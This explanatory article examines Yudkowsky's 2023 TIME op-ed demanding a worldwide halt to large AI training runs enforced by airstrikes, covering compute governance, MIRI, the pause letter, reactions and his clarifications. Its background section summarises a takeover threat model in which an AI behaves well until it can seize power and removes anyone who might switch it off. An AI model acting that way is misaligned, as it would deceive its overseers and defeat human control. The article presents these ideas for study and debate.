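# The 2023 TIME op-ed calling for a worldwide AI shutdown enforced by airstrikes on rogue data centers

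## Background: the author, the pause letter and the ideas at stake

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an opinion essay titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned for about two decades that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs and wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data center that violated the halt.

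### Training runs and where they happen

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand; they start out random and are adjusted through training. To train a language model, the computer runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The whole computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies training as the most computation-intensive part of AI development and notes that general performance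 improves predictably as developers apply more computation, which is why the runs keep growing.

Even one of the best chips would need centuries to complete one of the largest training runs, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. They usually use graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for drawing images but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, which requires very fast links. Distance slows the exchange, so developers pack the chips together in a group called a GPU cluster, usually in one data center.

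Large AI clusters use chips and electricity on an industrial scale. Sastry and colleagues describe one with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 units draw about 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, at a data center that probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Only about 140 data centers that large existed that year.

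Developers have long since gone past GPT-4, as the size of their data centers shows. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site it tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That is roughly ten times the capacity of a GPT-4-class site and more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Microsoft plans a site of more than 2,200 megawatts for 2028.

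Large AI data centers are hard to hide. In a satellite image with half-meter resolution, an analyst can pick out the broad flat roofs of the data halls, the electrical substation, the rows of backup generators along the walls and the large round fans of the cooling towers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Researchers at Epoch AI base their power estimates on such images, permits and company announcements, and reckon that the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

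An overhead image of a data center does not show the chips inside or what they are computing. Sastry and colleagues point out that most large data centers run other work besides AI, and that telling the two apart would take monitoring and reports from the owner. A determined state might also hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Training spread over many smaller sites, if it became practical, would make detection harder still. A government can therefore be fairly confident of finding a giant data center, but much less confident of knowing whether a forbidden training run is happening inside.

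AI is even harder to control once a training run is over, because the finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy, and each copy runs on a relatively small number of chips. The chips come from a very short supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. People who want to restrain AI therefore tend to focus on hardware and training, as the TIME essay does.

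Data centers are large, which makes them easy to see and to hit. Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines stand in the open, and that an attacker who disables enough of them can take the site offline without touching the servers. This was theoretical in 2023, but at the start of March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf and interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. It was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in any war. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted because it supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that a drone had landed near the Bahrain site and that only the two sites in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits.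 The episode is good evidence that data centers are fragile, but it doesn't show whether bombing them would enforce a ban on training.

### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979, left school in the eighth grade and taught himself from then on. He was at first an enthusiast for the Singularity, the supposed moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," he declared in 1998, in a line quoted by the magazine Arc. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the Singularity. He then came to think that a machine more intelligent than people would by default kill them, and the institute turned to working out how to build one that would not. The institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute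 (MIRI) since 2013.

His subject is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. TIME's note on the author called him a decision theorist and "widely regarded as a founder of the field". He has no comparable standing in mainstream machine learning, and his influence has come largely through writing, much of it on LessWrong, the online forum he started in 2009. In *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, Bhaimiya repeats a remark by OpenAI head Sam Altman, possibly meant as a jab, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.

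By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and according to Lawfare his pessimism has not changed since. MIRI changed course in 2023, the year of the essay. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists public communication and policy change as the new top priority. MIRI reasoned that solving alignment in time looked increasingly unlikely, while an agreement between governments to stop looked relatively more likely.

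MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction from 2025, lays out the argument behind the op-ed. There is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, so a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks, is likely to follow soon after a system that equals them. Long and difficult tasks require a system that pursues an objective and works around obstacles, so a superintelligence will act as though it has goals. Developers can't choose those goals with present methods. Training shapes a system's outward behavior but leaves in place whatever internal mechanisms happen to produce it, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that crave sugar. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw material, and with nobody around who might switch the system off or build a rival to it. People need that energy and material to live. They would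 lose to an opponent that thinks thousands of times faster than they do, and since everyone would be dead, no one could learn from the mistake. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or conscious.

Even people who take the danger seriously differ widely on the probability of extinction, which is nicknamed P(doom). MIRI's research leaders put it above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. Kevin Roose of The New York Times recalls, in a profile that ran in India's DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, that Yudkowsky told him 99.5 percent when they first met. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has given a 10 percent chance within twenty years and, on another occasion, a chance of more than 50 percent.

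Much of that spread comes from disagreement over the step about learning from mistakes. Engineers have made today's models tolerably well behaved through trial and error. MIRI's researchers hold that this method stops working when it matters most, because a system clever enough to take over would also know to behave until it could, and no safe test can reproduce a real chance at power. Someone who expects earlier systems to fail in visible, survivable ways can accept most of the other steps and still reach a far lower estimate.

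### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had brought language models to the general public. GPT-4 did very well on standardized tests written for people. Technology companies were by then in a race. Microsoft was already putting OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine, and Google was preparing to release its own chatbot, Bard.

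The response that drew most attention came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up in 2014. Its staff drafted an open letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organizations. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but the institute had embargoed it, and it made the news on the 29th, the day of Yudkowsky's essay. Someone had shared it on social media too early, and in the confusion false names got onto the list of signatories, as the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

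The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, though work on existing models could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write common safety rules, subject to independent audit. The signatories also wanted governments to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for the harm their systems caused.

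Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported that morning that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter. Bhaimiya gives the figure as 1,125. The signatories included Musk, Wozniak, Turing Award winner Bengio, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was itself building large models. The count on the institute's website later passed 31,000.

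The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute offered a rough definition, suggesting that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold. The letter also did not explain how to verify the pause or what should happen to a lab or country that continued anyway. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who opposed the idea, immediately objected that he saw no realistic way to carry out a moratorium without government enforcement, which he thought would be terrible policy.

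Other critics rejected the premise. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that the harms of AI had never come from systems being too powerful, and that the real harms included the concentration of power and damage to the information ecosystem. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton thought the letter added to the hype and would probably benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Yudkowsky also declined to sign, but because he thought a six-month pause, though better than nothing, was far too little.

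### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

Arguments about the essay often treat these terms as interchangeable. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an outcome that leaves people alive but permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines the category by moral weight and includes any risk whose significance is comparable to that of extinction or greater. The term describes how bad an outcome would be, but leaves open who would be wronged and what anyone may do to prevent it.

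Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Longtermists count extinction as the loss of all the lives that would have come later, as well as the deaths of the roughly eight billion people now alive. If humanity could otherwise last for millions of years, those future lives would vastly outnumber the present ones, so on this view even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh very large benefits to people living today.

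Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. Many of them fund malaria prevention or campaign against factory farming. Others accept longtermism and work on existential risk, including the risk from AI. MIRI has had ties to the movement and received money from it. Open Philanthropy, for years MIRI's largest funder, recommended about $2.1 million for the institute in 2019 and a further $7.7 million in 2020.

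A person can fear extinction without being a longtermist. Someone who gives no weight to future generations might still see a one percent chance that AI kills everybody in the next few decades. With eight billion people alive today, that is eighty million expected deaths, about the toll of the Second World War. Many people would simply say they don't want their children to die. Conversely, a longtermist may think extinction by AI very unlikely and worry about engineered pandemics, and an effective altruist may find concern for the distant future too speculative and fund bed nets instead.

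## What the essay argues and what it demands

Yudkowsky recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that TIME gave him one day to write the piece so that it would still be topical. He wrote it as a reply to the pause letter, whose signatories had worried about AI systems that compete with people at ordinary tasks. He was concerned with what happens after an AI becomes smarter than people, and he thought a lab might cross that line without noticing.

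Most of the text in TIME is argument, and the policy takes up only a few paragraphs near the end. Yudkowsky does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds a superhuman AI under conditions like today's, everyone on Earth dies.
2. Nobody can learn from a failed first attempt, because nobody survives it.
3. Working out how to build such an AI safely could take decades.
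4. No leading lab has a workable plan for doing it sooner.
5. Researchers and companies cannot stop by themselves, since others would carry on.
6. States must therefore stop all of them, everywhere.

### From extinction to a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky grants that people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, but says it would take precision, preparation and scientific insights that nobody has yet. Without them, he expects an AI that does not do what people want, does not care about living things, and can use the atoms people are made of for something else. He compares humanity's conflict with such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He argues that the AI would not stay inside computers, because anyone can already email a DNA sequence to a laboratory that will make the protein. He mostly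 gives TIME's readers his conclusion and analogies, and says little about why the AI would have goals of its own, which MIRI's later introduction explains at length.

Yudkowsky writes that "many researchers steeped in these issues" expect everyone to die, and the online text links those words to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), a survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median answers were a 20 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30 percent chance of the same outcome because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question mentions extinction. One respondent pointed out that the wording could even include a future far better than the present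 that fell well short of what was possible. At least nine of the 44 put one of the two probabilities above one half, so some respondents were also very pessimistic, but the survey is weak support for a claim about what most specialists expected.

In Yudkowsky's account, AI differs from other engineering because the first attempt has to succeed. He conceded in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post that the TIME essay links to, that none of the difficulties was impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His pessimism therefore depends on the claim that at some point a single error becomes fatal, and anyone who expects survivable failures first has much less reason to want an indefinite ban.

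Yudkowsky bases "decades" on a rough comparison. AI took more than sixty years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and he thinks that safety, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, which is thirty years or more. He doesn't explain why the time needed for safety research should be proportional to the history of AI, so the figure is better as an illustration of why six months would be too short than as a forecast.

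Yudkowsky also leaves out what people would lose from a thirty-year halt. A reader discussing his essay on LessWrong objected that people who expect advanced AI to cure aging would see such a ban as mass manslaughter, and put the deaths at 1.9 billion or more. That is about the number of people who die from all causes in thirty years, so the figure is right only if AI would deliver a cure almost immediately and nothing else would. The objection fails on Yudkowsky's premises anyway, because an AI that kills everyone also kills the people it might have cured. It is stronger for someone who puts the risk at one or two percent.

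Yudkowsky gives only brief evidence about the labs. OpenAI openly intended to have a future AI work out how to align AI, and he thinks hearing this should be enough to make a sensible person panic. He writes that DeepMind has no plan at all. He does not discuss Anthropic or any other developer, and he gives no argument for why an AI capable of useful alignment research would already be too dangerous to use.

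Yudkowsky reports that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but keep working because they believe others will go on if they quit. In 2026 he applied the same reasoning to the people in charge, arguing that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, his employers would replace him. He argues that a national ban would fail for a similar reason, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere else too. He therefore calls for force against countries that stay out, because a ban that binds only willing countries would not protect anyone.

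The argument establishes at most what governments would need to do, not whether they could be brought to do it, and Yudkowsky was not hopeful. He writes in the essay that if policy changed in this way, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened. He later commented under a copy of the essay on LessWrong that he was no great optimist about policy, but "There is just nothing else left."

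Yudkowsky also argues for stopping because AI systems might become conscious. He thought that if GPT-5 were as large an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, nobody could still say it was probably not self-aware. People who can't tell whether they are creating a conscious being, he argues, don't know what they are doing. In the most personal passage, he quotes an email his partner sent him on 16 March 2023, after a child named Nina had lost a tooth. She wrote that seeing GPT-4 do so well on standardized tests the same day had overwhelmed her. He argues that people who are grieving because a child may not grow up should not be playing "political chess" over a six-month pause.

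### The demands

In the order in which Yudkowsky gives them, the demands are:

1. An indefinite and worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. He sets no end date and describes no test that would allow training to resume. If the United States goes first, he adds, China has to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage.
2. No exceptions, including for governments and militaries.
3. The shutdown of all large GPU clusters and all large training runs. This goes well beyond the pause letter. Companies also use big clusters to run finished models for their customers, so a literal reading of this demand would switch off much of the existing industry.
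4. A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling would let AI systems become more capable. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, the ceiling would have to halve every year just to hold them level.
5. Immediate multinational agreements, so that banned work does not simply move abroad.
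6. Tracking of all GPUs sold. Taken literally, this would include the graphics cards in home gaming computers.
7. Willingness to destroy a rogue data center from the air.

Yudkowsky says that with "infinite freedom to write laws" he might make one exception, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that developers did not train them on text from the internet or to the level where they start talking or planning. He would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters. The conditions suggest that he fears systems that can reason generally and make plans, and that he treats the amount of computation as a stand-in for these abilities. His readiness to give up the exception also makes practical sense, because enforcing it would require inspectors to find out what each training run was for, which is much harder than checking whether a large run is taking place.

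Copies of the essay word the second demand slightly differently. The extracts a reader posted to the Effective Altruism Forum late on 29 March have "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." The full TIME text posted there in April has "No exceptions for governments and militaries", as does the passage quoted in VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. An editor most likely trimmed the sentence soon after publication. The policy is the same in both versions, because an earlier sentence in each already rules out exceptions for governments or militaries.

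### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky calls for force in one sentence. He writes that if intelligence indicates "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", his audience should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

He wrote this in the imperative without naming who should act, but the sentences around it deal with multinational agreements, diplomacy and allied nuclear countries, so he can only have had states in mind. Earlier he writes that "the rest of humanity ought to step in" to help the industry solve its collective action problem. Read alone, the quoted words could sound like a call to anybody, but every measure he goes on to list requires a government. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he confirmed that he had meant states protecting a ban that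 already worked, not an individual with a truck bomb.

The proposed airstrike targets a data center in a country that never joined the agreement. Yudkowsky nevertheless calls building it a violation of the moratorium, as though the ban also applied to countries that hadn't agreed to it. David Mathers objected on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day that attacking such a country is not a way of enforcing a treaty. Daniel Eth replied that if a state outside the Biological Weapons Convention flagrantly disregarded it, the members would probably retaliate too, perhaps with force. Mathers has the stronger argument about the wording, since a state cannot violate an agreement it never made. Eth's comparison shows only that other states might act anyway. Yudkowsky doesn't say what should happen to a member that cheats. The word "rogue" could apply to a secret site in a member country, but the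 sentence it appears in begins with a condition that mentions only countries outside the agreement.

As evidence, Yudkowsky asks for intelligence that the country "is building a GPU cluster". The country need not have begun a training run, or even finished construction. This standard makes some sense, because satellite images do not show what the chips are computing, and a government that waited for proof of a forbidden run might get it only after the run was over. But the allies could bomb a site intended for weather forecasting or ordinary cloud services. Yudkowsky does not say how sure they would have to be. He also omits the word "large" here, although he uses it when he tells governments to shut down their own clusters. He surely did not mean that a few dozen chips would justify an attack.

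The word "airstrike" ordinarily suggests conventional weapons, and Yudkowsky was explicit about this in 2026, when he wrote that if diplomacy failed "a conventional missile will do quite well". By "be willing", he was asking governments to adopt a standing policy for a situation that did not exist in March 2023, since there was no agreement yet and so no rogue data center outside it. He expected that a strike might start a war, and he wanted governments to accept that risk.

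### The nuclear sentence

Yudkowsky wants governments to state explicitly in international diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wants them to announce that allied nuclear countries will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Yudkowsky does not mention using nuclear weapons or threatening to, and he ruled out first use in a note two days later. He wrote about running a risk of nuclear war, which means doing something that might lead someone to start one, as the United States did when it blockaded Cuba in 1962. VICE misread this and reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. The mistake was easy to make, because he put a ranking of two catastrophes next to a statement about nuclear-armed allies and didn't say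 whose missiles he had in mind.

VICE's objection about the risk of war was stronger. Its writer focused on the United States and China and argued that either would respond to an airstrike on its soil with war. Yudkowsky's plan would ideally have both countries in the agreement, facing some smaller holdout together. But he makes no provision for one of them staying out, and in that case his policy would have one nuclear power bombing the other.

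He gives no explicit reason for ranking extinction by AI above nuclear war. The obvious reason is that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors, while he thinks a superhuman AI would leave none. That may well justify the ranking, but it doesn't by itself justify the strike, because the allies would be weighing a risk of nuclear war against a risk from one particular data center.

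Suppose a strike carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Its expected death toll is then 5 percent of everyone alive. If the strike is certain to prevent the training run, it saves more people than it kills, in expectation, only when the run has more than a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. That chance is the probability that the run produces a superhuman AI multiplied by the probability that such an AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky puts the second probability close to one, but he doesn't estimate the first, which might be tiny for a cluster of unknown size. If it were 1 percent, the strike would be expected to kill about five times as many people as it saved, even if he is right about how deadly a superhuman AI would be.

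Yudkowsky could reply that nobody can justify the 1 percent figure because, as he says in the essay, nobody knows how much computation is too much. He could add that leaving a cluster standing would encourage other countries to build bigger ones, and that the allies may never have to carry out a threat that everyone believes. These are reasonable answers, but they depend on judgments about AI progress and how governments behave under threat, so a person could accept that superintelligence would be fatal and still reject the strike.

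### What Yudkowsky left open

The one-day deadline may explain some of the gaps in the proposal, but not the airstrike line, because Yudkowsky recalls thinking he had worded that part quite carefully.

Yudkowsky doesn't say how many chips make a cluster large, how many FLOP make a training run large, or where the ceiling should start. MIRI supplied thresholds only in later proposals. He would have struggled to give a principled figure, because he believed that nobody could calculate in advance where the danger begins. VICE described the ceiling as a limit on "power draw", which is electricity, but Yudkowsky had written about computing power.

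He also doesn't say who would authorize a strike. It might be the United Nations Security Council, the countries in the agreement, by vote, or one president with a report from one intelligence agency. The choice matters a great deal when the evidence is a half-built data center of uncertain purpose.

Yudkowsky's essay mentions no warning, inspection or sanction that would come before an airstrike. Eth filled this gap with the natural assumption that governments would try diplomacy and then probably economic sanctions. He thought a smaller country might well give in before anyone used force. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that a strike would follow only if diplomacy failed.

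The essay also does not mention the people at the site, such as technicians and guards, or building workers if the data center is under construction. People elsewhere may depend on it for services unrelated to AI, as bank customers in the Gulf did in 2026. A day after publication, Yudkowsky acknowledged that enforcing a treaty could kill people, but he has not said how many deaths would be too many or whether the allies should warn the staff to leave.

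The hardest case is a violator with nuclear weapons. The sentence about running some risk of nuclear exchange implies that the allies should strike anyway, and Yudkowsky confirmed this in his note of 31 March. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he used the example of North Korea, which is believed to have around fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats warn its government that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it, but he thought the strike should go ahead despite the risk.

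## The first week: public reaction and the author's clarifications

The essay came up at the White House within a day. At the press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. He called them a thousand of the world's smartest people. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way.

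Doocy then turned to Yudkowsky, whom he described only as an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the White House transcript, he quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, and she again cited the comprehensive process. She gave much the same answer when he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and finished with "Thank you for the drama." The next reporter wanted to return to "a little more serious topic", Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

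The laughter is weak evidence of what anyone in the room thought about extinction, because Doocy had asked a deadpan question and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery. Some of Yudkowsky's readers compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts joke about an approaching comet. Jean-Pierre said the administration had seen "the letter", but she did not mention the essay or say whether the prediction was crazy. Nobody brought up airstrikes. The administration took no position on Yudkowsky's proposal and may not have known about it.

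### Headlines and early readers

TIME's headline included the phrase "Shut it All Down", and VICE reported in its headline that Yudkowsky thought nuclear war preferable to advanced AI, but neither headline used the word "bomb". VICE's headline was closer to what he wrote than its article, which made a mistaken claim about nuclear threats. The angriest reactions came on Twitter, where critics accused him of calling for violence and sometimes for nuclear first strikes.

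Some readers new to the subject reacted more calmly. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought that, if experts feared it, drastically slowing down made sense. Another favored safeguards and found the essay overwrought. The member acknowledged that four friends were too few to generalize from. Someone else on the forum objected that showing the essay to outsiders could put them off effective altruism. The reply was that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the essay never mentions the movement.

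Yudkowsky had described researchers who expect a catastrophe but keep working. An AI developer on the same forum said he had never met one, and that he and his colleagues worked on AI because they expected it to do good. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that he knew of many. Another participant, who often talked to staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, had met nobody working on AGI who put the chance of doom above 50 percent, but plenty who put it between 0.1 and 10 percent. If those estimates are typical, Yudkowsky overstated how many insiders shared his expectation, although a researcher who accepts a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would still need to justify doing the work.

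### A treaty with teeth

Most of the forum debate was about the use of force. Yudkowsky's defenders thought he was asking for an enforceable treaty, like the controls on nuclear and biological weapons, and that he differed from other advocates mainly in saying openly what enforcement could involve. One wrote that the proposal was not unusual for anyone who believed AGI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

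David Mathers thought that "with teeth" was a euphemism for war. He also objected that bombing countries outside a treaty is not treaty enforcement, and Yudkowsky later conceded this second point. On LessWrong, another critic added that governments rarely start wars even over real violations of arms treaties, so the strike would be an almost unprecedented breach of sovereignty. A defender there agreed that such cases were rare but thought that even a 10 percent risk of extinction this century put AI in the same class as nuclear and biological weapons. Some participants with much lower risk estimates than Yudkowsky's agreed with the defender. Others thought the plan made sense only for someone nearly certain of doom, and one who put the risk below 20 percent called bombing Chinese data centers suicidal.

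Another LessWrong reader complained that people were treating nuclear war as if it would reset the risk from AI. The reader argued that survivors of a nuclear war fought over AI alignment would hate the subject and find it harder to cooperate than people do now. This weakens Yudkowsky's ranking of nuclear war as better than extinction by AI, which holds only if the survivors don't go on to build the same AI. They would have to prevent that in a poorer and more suspicious world.

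Readers also disagreed about who the target was. One took "rogue datacenter" to mean a reckless company or even a terrorist cell, and hoped that a nuclear-armed government would deal with a site on its own soil before anyone had to bomb it. Someone replied that every data center on land is in some country's territory, and that a group could hardly build one capable of producing AGI unless that country allowed it.

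### The note of 30 March: lawful force

Yudkowsky responded on Twitter the day after publication to the charge that he had called for violence. He wrote a second note a day later, and a copy of the TIME essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April includes both notes as addenda.

Yudkowsky begins by saying that people who defy a law go to jail, and that guards will shoot them if they try to escape. A treaty that works, he says, may mean sanctions "that will starve families" or a war that kills people outright. He says he learned to admit this from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Orwell thought that totalitarians won support for brutal policies by describing them in vague euphemisms, so that nobody had to justify the harm. Heinlein thought that citizens without guns should not feel morally superior to the police officers and soldiers who used guns to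 defend them. Yudkowsky therefore considers it unfair to punish him for being frank. He says he described the harm partly to help honest opponents, who can now argue that the treaty isn't worth it.

He then distinguishes lawful from unlawful force, and argues that "violence" in ordinary speech often means the unlawful kind. Someone who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" doesn't mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that governments should abolish taxes. Yudkowsky thinks the rules many cities use to block new housing are wrong, and he admits that force ultimately backs them. He still doesn't endorse shooting a city councilor who enforces them, and he says the shooter would be misusing language if he called the councilor violent. He doesn't claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he says one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against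 American slavery.

Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction before he wrote the essay. On 10 February, he complained on Twitter that people were falsely accusing alignment researchers of advocating violence, then explained that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He said that he favored in principle using police or even soldiers to close laboratories that worked on superpathogens, and that he would wholeheartedly back a treaty against large training runs. He restated the distinction at greater length on 13 April 2026.

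A German reader on LessWrong answered that lawful killing is still violence. A person shot by a police officer is just as dead if the shooting was legal, whether or not they deserved it. If legal authority made the difference, the reader argued, the American bombing of Vietnam would count as non-violent. The reader respected Yudkowsky for being plain, since anyone who wants such a treaty to work has to support violent enforcement when diplomacy fails, but did not support the treaty. The reader argued that someone who would refuse to bomb a data center personally, even with the government's blessing, should not ask the government to do it.

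Much of this dispute is about the word "violence", because Yudkowsky openly says that people may die. His distinction between state force and violence answers anyone who accused him of encouraging individuals to attack data centers, but it doesn't show that an airstrike is not violent. Ordinary usage also supports him less than he suggests. People may not call tax collection violence, but most would call a bombing raid violent even if a parliament had voted for it.

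Yudkowsky also doesn't argue enough for the word "lawful." An alliance that bombs a country outside its treaty enforces a rule that the country never accepted, unlike a state that jails a burglar under a law that applies to him. In the note of 30 March, Yudkowsky moves from prisons to treaties as though only the scale changed.

Yudkowsky also writes in passing that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, though he allows that Orwell, who cared more about the number of actual dead bodies, had a point. Several defenders of the essay had taken comfort in the thought that a small country would probably give in before anyone fired a missile. On Yudkowsky's view, this shouldn't comfort them much, since governments would need almost as good a reason to make the threat as to carry it out. Orwell's view seems better here, because a threat that nobody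 has to carry out leaves the technicians at the data center alive.

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears wished he had been less frank. One worried that the essay would lose the goodwill of people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another would have kept the demand for an international ban but cut the two sentences about airstrikes and nuclear risk. A third person thought an extreme position might make moderate ones easier to accept. The White House exchange doesn't settle the matter, because Doocy quoted the prediction of extinction and could have asked the same question even if the essay hadn't mentioned military force.

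### The note of 31 March: nuclear risk and countries outside the treaty

The next day, Yudkowsky denied that he had suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to join the agreement. He meant that the allies should be willing to destroy a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, even if the country building it threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wanted them to risk a nuclear exchange that the other country would start. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to give it up in order to add "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden acts.

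Yudkowsky also wrote that his meaning was clear from any plain reading, unless someone had already lied to the reader about it. That is too strong, because even one of the essay's defenders misread it. Daniel Eth had written that the military response might plausibly include nuclear weapons. When Bensinger asked him where Yudkowsky had said so, Eth withdrew the remark, citing Yudkowsky's clarification. A hostile reader could have made the same mistake without lying.

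The note refutes the charge that Yudkowsky called for a nuclear first strike, but it confirms that he would support attacking a nuclear power's data center. This rules out the milder reading that "rogue" meant only a terrorist cell or a runaway company. One critic on LessWrong agreed that Yudkowsky had not called for a nuclear first strike, but still objected that he was asking people to accept an attack that could provoke a nuclear second strike.

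Yudkowsky thinks that announcing the policy in advance would make such a war less likely. In his example, Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that large training runs could kill their entire populations. Russia starts building a large GPU cluster and promises to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. If the Russians expect the allies to back down, they will keep building. The allies, who think they will die if they do nothing, will attack. Russia then has to choose between retaliating and abandoning its promise, a choice it might have avoided if it had known from the start that the allies would strike. Yudkowsky blames this kind of ambiguity for both world wars. He adds that the allies should be explicit even if they are wrong about AI, because the Russians still need to know what the allies will do.

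This is a sensible way to prevent a war caused by misunderstanding, but it doesn't prevent one in which Russia understands the threat and builds the cluster anyway. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would happen if China gave the United States three months to disband OpenAI or face a nuclear attack. He thought the chance of compliance was almost zero, because giving in once would invite further demands. The example overstates Yudkowsky's proposal, which is for a conventional attack, but a government could refuse a conventional ultimatum for the same reason.

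A holdout government that shared the allies' fear would have a strong reason to join the treaty, or at least not to build the cluster. The country most likely to be bombed is therefore one whose leaders don't believe the argument, and they will see the allies' announcement as an attempt to keep a valuable technology from a rival. Yudkowsky had wanted to reassure China on this point, but he doesn't say what would persuade a country that remained suspicious.

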